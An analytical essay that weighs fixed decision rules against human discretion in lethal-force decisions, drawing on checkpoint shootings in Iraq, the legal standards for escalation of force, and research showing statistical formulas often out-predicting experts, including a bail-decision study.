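# Fixed rules and human judgment in decisions to use lethal force

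## What is being compared when a rule replaces a person

A lethal decision is a decision about whether to use force that is likely to kill. Soldiers and police officers make lethal decisions, and some weapon systems now select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. These decisions can follow a fixed decision rule, a procedure set in advance that gives the same output for the same inputs, or rest on discretion, the freedom to judge each case oneself. Armies and police forces combine the two, and whether rules or people do better may depend on which part of the decision is being compared.

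In an ordinary case, a car drives towards a military checkpoint at dusk. The soldiers see headlights and hear an engine. The driver could be a suicide bomber or a civilian. The car has not slowed down, and the soldiers have a few seconds to wave, shine a light, fire a warning shot, fire at the driver, or let it keep coming.

A similar shooting happened in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq, on 18 January 2005, though it involved a foot patrol rather than a checkpoint. In *'Why did they shoot us . . . we were just going home?'*, the photographer Chris Hondros described a car about 100 metres away, just after sundown, that sounded more as if it was accelerating than braking. When it was perhaps 50 yards away, someone shouted to stop the car and someone fired what sounded like warning shots. Less than a second later, by his estimate, the patrol opened fire. The soldiers killed a man and a woman in the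 front seats, and six children climbed out of the back. The US military said in *Iraqis Killed Attempting to Drive Through Military Patrol* (DVIDS, 2005) that the car had tried to speed through the patrol and that soldiers had first used hand signals. Samar Hassan, one of the daughters, told Reuters (2013) that the family was returning from a hospital. According to a memo published by Reading the Pictures (2011), the driver evidently could not tell that anyone was warning him to stop.

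### The five parts of the decision

It is tempting to treat "shoot or don't shoot" as one judgment. It is at least five, and they can go wrong separately.

The soldiers first have to notice cues such as distance, speed, the sound of the engine, and whether the driver reacts. The layout of the road heavily affects which cues are available. Human Rights Watch (2005) reported that US checkpoint procedures called for successive alert, warning and stop lines on the approach, an area for searching cars, and another from which soldiers watch over the rest of the checkpoint. Soldiers learn much more from a driver who passes a lit sign and a row of speed bumps without braking than from one who passes an unlit man waving in the dark. In March 2005, US soldiers at a roadblock near Baghdad killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer escorting a freed hostage. Their company had put out no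 warning signs or speed bumps that night.

Next, the soldiers combine the cues into an estimate of threat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting* describes this step in unusual detail for the Calipari case. The soldiers' estimates of the car's speed ran from 50 to 80 miles per hour. A car covers 100 metres in about four and a half seconds at the lower speed and in under three at the higher. The soldier who fired was counting seconds and working out the speed in his head while thinking about his daughters. The same soldiers had already turned back 15 to 30 vehicles, none of which got more than a few metres past the alert line, so a car that kept coming was unusual, but that was far from proof that it was hostile. How far the soldiers should raise their estimate of threat also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the cars that come up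 the road.

The estimate then has to meet a threshold. Suppose the soldiers put the chance of an attack at p. Let H stand for the harm of killing harmless people in the car and A for the harm of letting an attacker through. If the only choices are to fire or to hold fire, firing carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × H and holding fire one of p × A. Firing is then the less harmful choice when

p > H / (H + A).

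If a missed attack and a mistaken shooting are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent chance of attack. If a missed attack is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Two soldiers who agree that the chance of an attack is 30 percent can therefore disagree about firing because they weigh the two harms differently, even if neither has misjudged the car.

That formula assumed two options, and the fourth part of the decision is to ask whether there are more. The option set is the list of actions that the decision-maker considers. If a barrier across the road would stop the car whoever is driving, and would only dent its bumper, there is almost no value of p at which firing is still the better choice, even though nobody's estimate of the driver has changed. Such a barrier is a nonlethal alternative, an action that meets the purpose without killing. Earlier choices often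 determine whether one is available. The Minneapolis Police Department's *Force Option- Firearms* warns officers that drawing a gun too early may limit their alternatives and their ability to talk to the person in front of them.

The last step is learning from the result. After the Calipari shooting, the US inquiry recommended telling Iraqis how to behave at checkpoints and making soldiers consider what a driver can see. This was institutional learning, and it took months. The soldiers themselves get uneven feedback. They find out who was in the car when they fire, but if a driver turns round and leaves, they never learn whether they frightened off a bomber or a man going home. Even basic facts about the result can be uncertain. According to the statement on DVIDS, the six Tal Afar children were unharmed, but Hondros watched a medic bind a boy's bleeding back, and Samar Hassan described her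 brother's wound as serious.

### Who applies the rule, and what kind of rule it is

A rule can replace human judgment in any one of these parts and leave the rest to people. It also doesn't require a machine. In a checkpoint drill, soldiers signal when a car reaches one line, fire a warning shot at the next, and fire at the car if it crosses the last. In practice the soldiers still use a good deal of judgment, because they have to decide whether the driver has seen the signal.

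A machine does not have to follow a simple rule, either. People often use the word "algorithm" for four kinds of procedure, which differ in where the decision comes from.

In a hand-written rule, a person states the conditions outright. Examples include the checkpoint drill and the program of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in a given area, which is described in *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons. The same entry says that Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, detects objects by radar and judges them by cues such as direction and speed. Cues like these work well in the air. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, points out that a machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner but still have trouble telling an insurgent without a uniform from a local man carrying a gun for self-defence. The car at dusk is also a hard case, because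 a family in a hurry and a bomber can drive the same way.

People choose the inputs to a fitted formula, such as speed or time of day, and the weight of each input is calculated from past cases. Psychologists call this mechanical or actuarial prediction. When a person combines the same information in their head, they call it clinical prediction, because the first studies were of clinicians. Armed forces already use something similar to a fitted formula when they plan air strikes. The US military's collateral damage estimation methodology, which writers with military service explain in Just Security, estimates how many civilians a strike may kill or injure from population density, building strength, time of day and historical data. Under the rules for the operation, that number determines which rank of officer may approve the strike. Before planners get an estimate, they must work through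 a list of milder options, such as a delayed fuse, a different angle of attack or a shifted aim point. The procedure therefore covers the estimate, part of the threshold and part of the option set, but staff must still replace its standard figures when they have better intelligence.

A learned classifier can take over some of the work of noticing relevant facts, as well as combining them. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it learns its own way of sorting new ones, often from raw images. Lewis cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software scanned drone video and suggested which objects were people, buildings or vehicles. A classifier's quality depends on its training examples, and its users often cannot see why it gave a particular answer.

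A planning system has a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of what each action is likely to lead to. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal while minimizing whatever it is designed to minimize, such as time or risk. For the car at dusk, a classifier might return "threat, 0.3", while a planner might return "light the sign, lower the barrier, move two soldiers behind the concrete, look again in two seconds". Of the four, only the planner builds a course of action for the particular case, and it can use only the actions its designers have given it.

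All four can be fixed decision rules in the sense used here, provided the software does not change during use or choose at random. A fixed rule can therefore be complex, and the complaint that rules are too simple for war applies mainly to short hand-written ones. However, a soldier, a judge or a driver can read a checkpoint drill beforehand and know what will happen, which nobody can do with a large classifier.

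An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States still dispute the legal status of such weapons. The term describes who acts but does not specify how the decision is made, so it includes a sentry gun with a one-line program. It excludes a sophisticated planner that advises a lieutenant, because the planner is not a weapon.

The available evidence covers these procedures unevenly. Seventy years of studies have compared experts with fitted formulas and short hand-written rules, but only at combining cues. Records of checkpoint shootings concern people who apply a hand-written drill with wide discretion. Cases in which someone found a way not to shoot are evidence about discretion when people look for options. Research on machines that look for such options concerns planning systems, which usually rely on learned classifiers to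 interpret the scene. A formula's success at prediction is therefore weak evidence about how a planner would perform, and no evidence that a sentry gun would have done better in Tal Afar.

### The law in brief

Two bodies of law may apply to the car. In armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters, subject to three principles. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. In policing, the main principles are necessity and last resort, so officers may use lethal force only to protect life, when other means will not do. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), an account of an International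 Committee of the Red Cross expert meeting, explains that proportionality protects only bystanders in war but also protects the suspect in policing.

The 22 experts at that meeting discussed nearly the same case, a car that speeds towards a clearly marked checkpoint and ignores an order to stop. Soldiers may attack if they know that the driver is a fighter, and policing rules apply if they know that he is a civilian. Usually they do not know which he is, and for that situation the experts broadly agreed on escalation of force, a sequence of warnings and measures from signs and signals up to lethal fire. They disagreed about why the law requires it. Many derived it from the duty to take precautions in attack, others from policing law or from self-defence. The dispute has practical consequences, since some of the experts held that soldiers in doubt may not use any force under the law of hostilities,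 whereas policing law would let them use some force to stop the car.

Police rules put more weight on what else the officer could do. The US Department of Justice allows its officers to use force only when no reasonably effective, safe and feasible alternative appears to exist. The *National Consensus Policy On Use Of Force* (2020), a model policy for US police, allows the use of a firearm against a car driven deliberately at an officer only if the officer has exhausted other reasonable means of defence.

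Soldiers usually work from rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how its members may use force, rather than directly from the law. These rules reflect policy as well as law. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, lists among their purposes providing guidance from the President down to deployed units and controlling the transition from peace to combat. The rules are often stricter than the law, but they still allow self-defence, which covers most checkpoint shootings. Under the standing rules of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent".

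Hostile intent is a perceived readiness to attack, and armies judge it differently. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, lawyers and observers of the war in Afghanistan. US forces may act in self-defence against hostile intent if the threat is imminent, even if it is not immediate. France, Germany and Britain limited self-defence to attacks under way or about to happen, and their troops needed separate authorisation to fire on hostile intent alone. Training examples of hostile intent included speeding towards a checkpoint past warning signs. One US commander recalled a car that fitted the pattern but was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. In his view, the soldier had followed the rules and the Afghans had done nothing wrong. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that imprecise US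 definitions have led many soldiers to misunderstand when self-defence is the legal ground for firing.

These standards are stated in words. US forces, for example, have asked for "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful, and a soldier can act on that phrase without putting a number on it. To program a machine to apply the same standard, somebody has to choose a number, or choose training examples that imply one. Programming the machine therefore reveals a choice that goes unstated when a soldier uses discretion.

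### What "better" could mean

The most obvious measure is how many harmless people die. A harmless case treated as a threat is a false positive, and when an attack results from mistaking a person or object for a lawful target, the error is called misidentification. A second measure is how many attackers get through. If threat estimates are no more accurate, raising the threshold for using force means that fewer harmless people die but more attackers get through. Only better estimates or a wider set of options can improve both measures at once. A claim that a rule "reduces civilian deaths" therefore means little unless we also know how the rule changed the number of missed attacks.

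The comparison should also include whether the mission succeeds. A checkpoint is meant to let ordinary traffic pass and keep weapons out, so one that nobody dares approach has failed even if no one dies there. Too much restraint can also make a mission fail. Gaston reports a human rights investigator's account of French troops in the Central African Republic whose permission to use force was so narrow that armed gangs taunted them with the remains of the gangs' victims.

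Like cases should also be treated alike. Whether a family lives should not depend on which soldier is on duty, or on whether he mistakes 50 miles per hour for 80. Fixed rules have a built-in advantage in consistency, but it matters less than it seems to, because a rule can be consistent and still be bad, such as one that has a gun fire on every car.

There is also disagreement about how good a machine would have to be. Lewis sets out two positions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow requires it to tell civilians from fighters perfectly, since we expect that of soldiers. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept some risk to civilians, as we do with medicines and bridges, if it is lower than the risk a human soldier would pose. Lewis leans towards the comparison with soldiers because real soldiers have killed civilians by mistake in many wars. That test seems more workable, but it doesn't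 specify whether to compare the machine with the average soldier, the best trained, or one at the end of a twelve-hour watch.

A fair comparison also has to hold equipment and circumstances constant. If only the machine has a thermal camera, or only its checkpoint has a barrier, that difference may explain a better result. A missed attacker also does less harm at an unmanned checkpoint, which lowers A in the formula above and raises the threshold for firing. An unmanned checkpoint could spare more families for that reason alone, even if the machine is no better at judging who is in the car.

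## Why formulas usually predict better than experts

Since the 1920s psychologists have given experts and formulas roughly the same facts about a person, had each predict something such as whether he will break parole, and checked the predictions against the outcome. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed these studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He examined only one part of a decision, how the facts are combined into a prediction.

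### What the comparisons found

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first comparison of a formula with experts to a 1928 study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

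In a 1943 study, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of a formula. The formula used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both numbers as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

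Meehl found about 20 such studies. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. Meehl had earlier counted one study in the experts' favor, but its result depended on a statistical error.

The best-known later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent. In the version that Grove and Meehl describe, a difference as large as 50 percent correct against 60 percent counted as a win. The formula won in 64 studies, the expert won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties.

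The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less, so the ties are better results for the formulas than they appear. The experts' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formulas. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which many people would expect to be their best source. The eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a kind of case that should be left to people. A separate analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners reached a similar result, with a 13 percent gain for statistical methods in its most stringent sample.

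In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples of workers and students in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* to compare the predictions of formulas and experts. They measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means that a prediction is useless and 1 that it is perfect. For job performance, formulas reached .44 and experts .28, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information about the applicants. For college grades, the figures were .58 and .48, and for other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, they were .47 and .46. In one small study of 38 students, faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54. When Kuncel and colleagues corrected more strictly for formulas fitting the quirks of their original samples, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

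Predicting violence matters more for lethal decisions, but for a long time the evidence that formulas do it better was weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews that had favoured structured methods and found that 89 percent of the underlying studies had serious flaws and two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Many used court decisions as a stand-in for experts' judgments. The same group's later, stricter analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), included only studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgment. These 31 studies covered 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and the result held after the team allowed for weak studies.

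### Where people lose accuracy

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what information to look at and recording it, but bad at combining it. His clearest example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors scored the features of each patient's biopsy, then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival.

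The usual formula is linear. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The x's are the cues, such as speed or distance, and each w sets how much its cue counts. The formula uses the same weights for every case, whereas a person's weights can change from one case to the next. Kuncel and colleagues describe an assessor who gives more importance to past achievements for one candidate than for another. The assessor may have a good reason, but in research comparing judges' predictions with those made from their own average weights, such departures usually make the prediction worse.

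A little algebra shows why. Suppose that a person's judgment consists of a steady score plus a random part that has nothing to do with the outcome. Let r be the correlation between the steady score and the outcome, and let V and N be the variances of the steady and random parts. The judgment as a whole then correlates with the outcome at

r × √(V / (V + N)).

If the random part of a person's judgments varies as much as the steady part, a correlation of .50 falls to about .35. Even a person who knows exactly what matters can lose almost a third of their accuracy this way.

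In an invented example, soldiers at a checkpoint score each car from 0 to 10 on three cues: speed, failure to react to signals, and resemblance to a car in an intelligence warning. Car A scores 8, 4 and 3. Car B scores 4, 7 and 7. With a weight of 1 on each cue, A gets 15 and B gets 18. If the soldiers fire a warning shot at any car that scores above 17, they fire one at B but not at A.

Now suppose a soldier's weights match the formula's on average but vary from day to day. On Monday he focuses on the engine noise, and his weights are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6. Car A gets 17.8 and B gets 16.2, so he fires a warning shot at the wrong car. On Tuesday, after a briefing about the wanted car, his weights are 0.4, 1.2 and 1.4. Car A gets 12.2 and B gets 19.8, so he agrees with the formula again. The variation caused Monday's error, even though his average weights over the two days are exactly right.

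Behavioural scientists call this kind of inconsistency noise, and it also occurs between people. Mullainathan, an economist who studies courts, says that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. A shared formula removes both kinds of noise, but any error in the formula remains.

Kuncel and colleagues report that studies have typically found little or no extra accuracy from experts noticing things that a weighted sum misses, which could have made up for their inconsistency. The best-known exceptions are broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

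### Why crude weights do well

If inconsistency is the main problem, a formula that copies an expert should predict better than the expert. Researchers tested this by fitting a linear formula to each expert's past judgments and using it in the expert's place, a procedure they called bootstrapping. In one study, 80 graduate students at Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten facts about each one. For all 80, the formula fitted to their judgments predicted the grades better than they did.

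Dawes and Corrigan then tested whether the experts' weights improved the predictions. For each task, they built 10,000 formulas with weights of random size, fixing only the direction of each cue so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table gives the average correlation with the real outcome in four of their comparisons.

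| Task | Experts | Formulas copying the experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

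Random weights predicted about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights beat both in every row. The experts had chosen the cues and judged whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes could detect no further benefit from their judgments of how much each cue mattered.

This works because sums with different weights tend to put cases in much the same order. If two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80, even though each gives double weight to a different cue. If the cues correlate at .50, the two scores correlate at about .93. If the best weights in the checkpoint example were really 1, 1.5 and 0.5, car A would score 15.5 and car B 18, so the equal-weight formula would still have picked the right car.

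Equal weights work well only if the cues are first put on a common scale. Adding a raw test score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7 makes the total depend almost entirely on the test score. This may explain why Grove and Meehl found, across 136 studies, that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas. Fitted weights also predict better when there are enough past cases, which Dawes puts at roughly 15 to 20 per cue. The personality-test study had 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 patients per score, and fitted weights predicted much better. The student-grade studies had only nine students per cue, and equal weights predicted better.

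More complex formulas aren't always more accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around human psychology, it predicts reoffending no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. With good records, however, newer methods can improve on older formulas. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* reports that machine-learning tools predict reoffending better than conventional risk assessments. It also describes a tool at a New York prison that wrongly denied people parole.

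### The bail study and the missing outcomes

Most of the classic studies used grades, diagnoses or job ratings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied real decisions with serious consequences. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers had records of 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. They set aside about 200,000 for a final check, trained an algorithm on four fifths of the rest and tested it on the remaining fifth. The algorithm, which did not use race, combined many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

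Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, including nearly half of the 1 percent whom the algorithm rated most likely to miss court. Fifty-six percent of the defendants released from that riskiest group missed court.

This comparison is harder to make than one based on exam grades, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The judges' decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, a problem researchers call selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on evaluating predictions in such cases, points out that the released defendants are not a random sample. Suppose judges jail every young man with a gang tattoo and the tattoos are not in the data. The algorithm then has outcomes only for young men without gang tattoos, most of whom come to court, so it rates young men in general as safe to release.

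Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this by using differences between judges. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of their defendants. The next most lenient fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, and their defendants' rate of missed court appearances was 9.9 percent lower. The researchers then simulated jailing the same extra share of the people whom the most lenient judges had released, starting with those at highest predicted risk. In this simulation, missed appearances fell by 20.1 percent. The researchers knew every outcome they needed because the lenient judges had released everyone in the simulation.

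For their main estimates, the researchers simulated an algorithm that made all the decisions. They had to make a bolder assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent without increasing missed appearances. Under a very pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the reduction in missed appearances was 58 percent as large and the reduction in jailing was 44 percent as large.

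These results come from simulations that assume judges always follow the algorithm. In practice, judges could override it, which could improve or worsen the results. The gains were also smaller in data on felony defendants from 40 large US counties, where the algorithm reduced the combined rate of missed appearances and new arrests by 18.8 percent at the same release rate.

The same study supports the explanation based on inconsistency. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions, without giving it data on what defendants later did. Using those predictions to decide whom to jail achieved roughly half the improvement of the algorithm trained on outcomes. Imitations of individual judges also beat the real judges, so the gain did not come only from averaging many opinions. The judges had information the imitation lacked, including how defendants behaved and dressed,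 and this seems to have made their decisions worse. The gains from sophisticated machine learning were only 25 percent larger than those from logistic regression, an older, standard statistical formula.

Kleinberg and colleagues also criticize earlier psychological research for largely ignoring selective labels, for example by looking only at people whom an employer had hired. They say this makes the research's robustness hard to judge. The criticism seems fair, though it applies less to studies such as Sarbin's, where every student received grades. De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers saw, because if experts always jail a certain kind of person, there are no released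 people of that kind to learn from.

### Do the conditions hold for lethal decisions?

The formulas in these studies were developed under helpful conditions. Researchers had the cues on file, could look up the outcomes, and had enough similar past cases with known results to fit the formulas and check them. Decisions to use lethal force meet these conditions unevenly.

A search can settle whether a car carried a bomb, but it is much harder to establish whether the driver showed hostile intent, because nobody can check what a dead driver was planning. An algorithm trained on soldiers' reports of hostile intent would learn to predict those reports, including the mistaken ones. Dawes thought a formula could still be useful without a measurable outcome if people knew which cues mattered and in which direction. A checkpoint drill is roughly a formula of this sort. It can make soldiers more consistent,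 but nobody can show that it makes them more accurate without outcomes to check their decisions against.

Dawes's argument relies on people recording cues well, which is harder when deciding whether to use lethal force than in an office. The soldiers in the Calipari shooting could not agree on the car's speed. Radar would settle that, but not whether the driver had seen the signal.

Each cue must also keep predicting the same outcome. Kuncel and colleagues say that linear formulas cope well with changes in the cues' weights unless a cue suddenly starts to predict the opposite outcome, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. Job applicants have little reason to make a good test score a bad sign, but a bomber who learns that soldiers fire at fast cars has good reason to drive slowly, which could reverse what a car's speed indicates.

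A formula with ten cues needs 150 to 200 past cases, according to Dawes's rule of thumb. That many cars pass through a busy checkpoint in a short time, but almost none of them carry attackers. If one car in a thousand carried a bomb, there would be about 200 attackers in 200,000 cars, but probably none in a data set of 200. Nobody can work out which cues distinguish attackers from families using data on families alone.

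The problem of selective labels is worse at a checkpoint than in a bail court. In the bail data, outcomes were missing only for people who were jailed. At a checkpoint, they are missing both when drivers turn away and when soldiers fire. A search may show that a dead driver had no bomb, but nobody can find out whether he would have braked in the next ten metres. The comparison of strict and lenient judges also required similar cases to reach different judges and every case to have a file. Armies could collect similar data if they rotated units between checkpoints and logged every car, including the thousands that passed without trouble.

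The case for formulas is stronger in some military settings than for a soldier looking at headlights at dusk, because the predictions fit the conditions better. Planners who estimate the civilian harm from an air strike have their inputs on file beforehand, and investigators can count casualties afterwards if they can reach the site. Air defence crews have radar tracks of incoming objects.

People may also judge better in natural conditions than in these studies. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of research notes updated in 2025, contrasts this literature with experiments in which people do very well using simple rules of thumb on familiar problems. One explanation it considers is that experts' judgments are about as good as a brain can manage with little information and little time. That would excuse a soldier's errors without showing that he predicts better than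 a machine, which can apply the formula in the same few seconds if its sensors supply the cues.

### A prediction still leaves a decision to make

Even an excellent formula would supply only p, the chance that the driver is an attacker, and not the threshold for firing. In an overview of violence risk tools, Palo Alto University reports that an average of 41 percent of people rated high-risk went on to commit violence. At the checkpoint, a 41 percent chance of attack would fall between the two example thresholds of 20 and 50 percent, so whether it justified firing would depend on how much worse a missed attack is than a mistaken shooting. More data could improve the 41 percent estimate but could not determine how to compare those harms.

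Kleinberg and colleagues make the same distinction for courts. They chose to study bail decisions because the law ties them to a prediction. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where a judge also weighs remorse, deterrence and what the offender deserves. An algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge can therefore still be a poor guide to the sentence.

Dawes describes a case closer to lethal force, although it concerned the choice of a bullet rather than a decision to shoot. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would more reliably stop a person from firing back. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts to support the bullet it favored. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and identified three main criteria from their answers: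 stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored each available bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

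The equal weights probably explain only part of the improvement. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both effectiveness and harm, so any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight. Much of the improvement came from scoring the whole list instead of arguing about two bullets.

Studies of prediction mostly leave out the step of finding alternatives. New York judges could jail a defendant, release him or set an amount of bail, and some courts can add conditions such as electronic monitoring. To compare judges with the algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the choice to release or jail. That was reasonable for measuring predictions, but the study did not test whether judges or algorithms are better at finding an alternative to jail.

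## What checkpoint shootings show about judging threats

Soldiers at a checkpoint have a few seconds to judge an approaching car, whereas a New York judge has a file on each defendant and the court later learns who turned up. But the US military and its allies did keep some records of the times when soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan took an approaching car for a threat, and these are the closest thing available to a test of how often that judgment is right. The records are patchy, and most come from the forces that did the shooting, but they all show that most of the people the soldiers shot were harmless. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen even when soldiers read the warning signs well.

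### The drill, step by step

An escalation-of-force incident begins when soldiers decide that a car is too close or too fast. Truthout's *Iraq*, an article on leaked US military logs, describes the sequence set out in an official manual. The soldiers start with noise and light, such as horns, flash-bang devices and flares. If the car keeps coming, they fire warning shots into the air or near the car, then shoot at its tyres and engine. They may aim at the driver only as a last resort.

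Each step is both a warning and a test of the driver's intent. If he doesn't brake, the soldiers have reason to think he means to attack, so they move to the next step. That reasoning works only if harmless drivers nearly always notice the signal, understand it and manage to stop.

Some drivers do not realize they have to stop at a checkpoint. Human Rights Watch (2003) described an Iraqi driver who could see no signs or lights and did not understand that he had to stop. Soldiers killed him and three of his children, the youngest eight years old. Human Rights Watch's *Hearts and Minds*, a longer report from the same year, adds that US soldiers understood Iraqi hand gestures poorly and sometimes shouted contradictory orders in English, telling people both to stay in the car and to get out.

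*Documents received from the Department of the Army*, a set of files obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union, records the death of Ali Salem Gaber, aged 22. A patrol 200 metres away shone a spotlight on his vehicle, shot out the tyres, fired to the left of the vehicle and then fired into the engine block. Gaber died within minutes from leg wounds, and a search of the vehicle found no contraband. The investigating officer found that the soldiers had followed their rules of engagement. He also recommended bullhorns, because a driver may not hear someone shouting from 200 metres.

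Other drivers notice the warnings but cannot comply. In September 2008, a US convoy in Ninewah province met a pickup truck whose elderly driver had cataracts. He apparently missed the shouting, the waving and the soldiers' raised weapons. He noticed the warning shots and tried to stop, but his brakes were poor. He lost control of the truck, and the soldiers shot him dead.

The steps that come before shooting at the driver can also kill. In Ramadi in June 2005, US marines fired at the front grille of a car that had ignored their hand signals. It was about 100 metres away and moving at 40 to 45 miles per hour, which left them five or six seconds. They then fired at the driver. Seven of the eleven people in the car died, two of them children. The person who logged the incident believed that the shots meant to disable the car had passed through it close to the floor, where the family had put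 the children. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who became the second-ranking US commander in Iraq in January 2006, told the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes that warning shots can ricochet and that shots at an engine can miss.

The checkpoint records cannot show whether a machine would have done better than the soldiers, because no army tested one there. They also don't show how soldiers act without rules, because these soldiers were following a drill, though they had wide discretion and their methods were far from standardized. In Gaber's case, the investigator blamed no one for breaking the drill and proposed changing it, which supports improving the drill at least as much as improving the soldiers.

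### What the armies counted

During the first months of the occupation of Iraq, the US military kept no statistics on the civilians it killed. Human Rights Watch compiled a list for Baghdad from interviews, police records, press reports and other sources. It estimated that US soldiers killed 94 civilians there in legally questionable circumstances between May and September 2003, including some during house raids and after ambushes. The organisation had itself confirmed only 20 of the 94 deaths.

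Figures specific to checkpoints and convoys came later. In June 2006, Alastair Macdonald of Reuters reported that, according to the US military, its troops had shot dead some 350 Iraqi civilians in escalation-of-force incidents during 2005, or about seven a week. Commanders began tracking such incidents only in July 2005, so the figures for earlier months were presumably reconstructed. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff paper, gives more than 500 civilian casualties from such incidents in the first half of 2005. Casualties normally include the wounded, so both figures can be right.

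Macdonald also quoted an unnamed senior military intelligence source, who said there were about 4,000 incidents in 2005 and that less than 2 percent of them had involved an actual threat. That would be fewer than 80 incidents. Reuters could not confirm either of the source's numbers. This is the only published estimate for Iraq of how often such incidents involved a real threat, and it comes from a single source.

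The 2 percent covers only cars that had already alarmed the soldiers, because an incident starts only then. The share of attackers among all cars on the road must have been far lower, so the figure is not a base rate for traffic as a whole.

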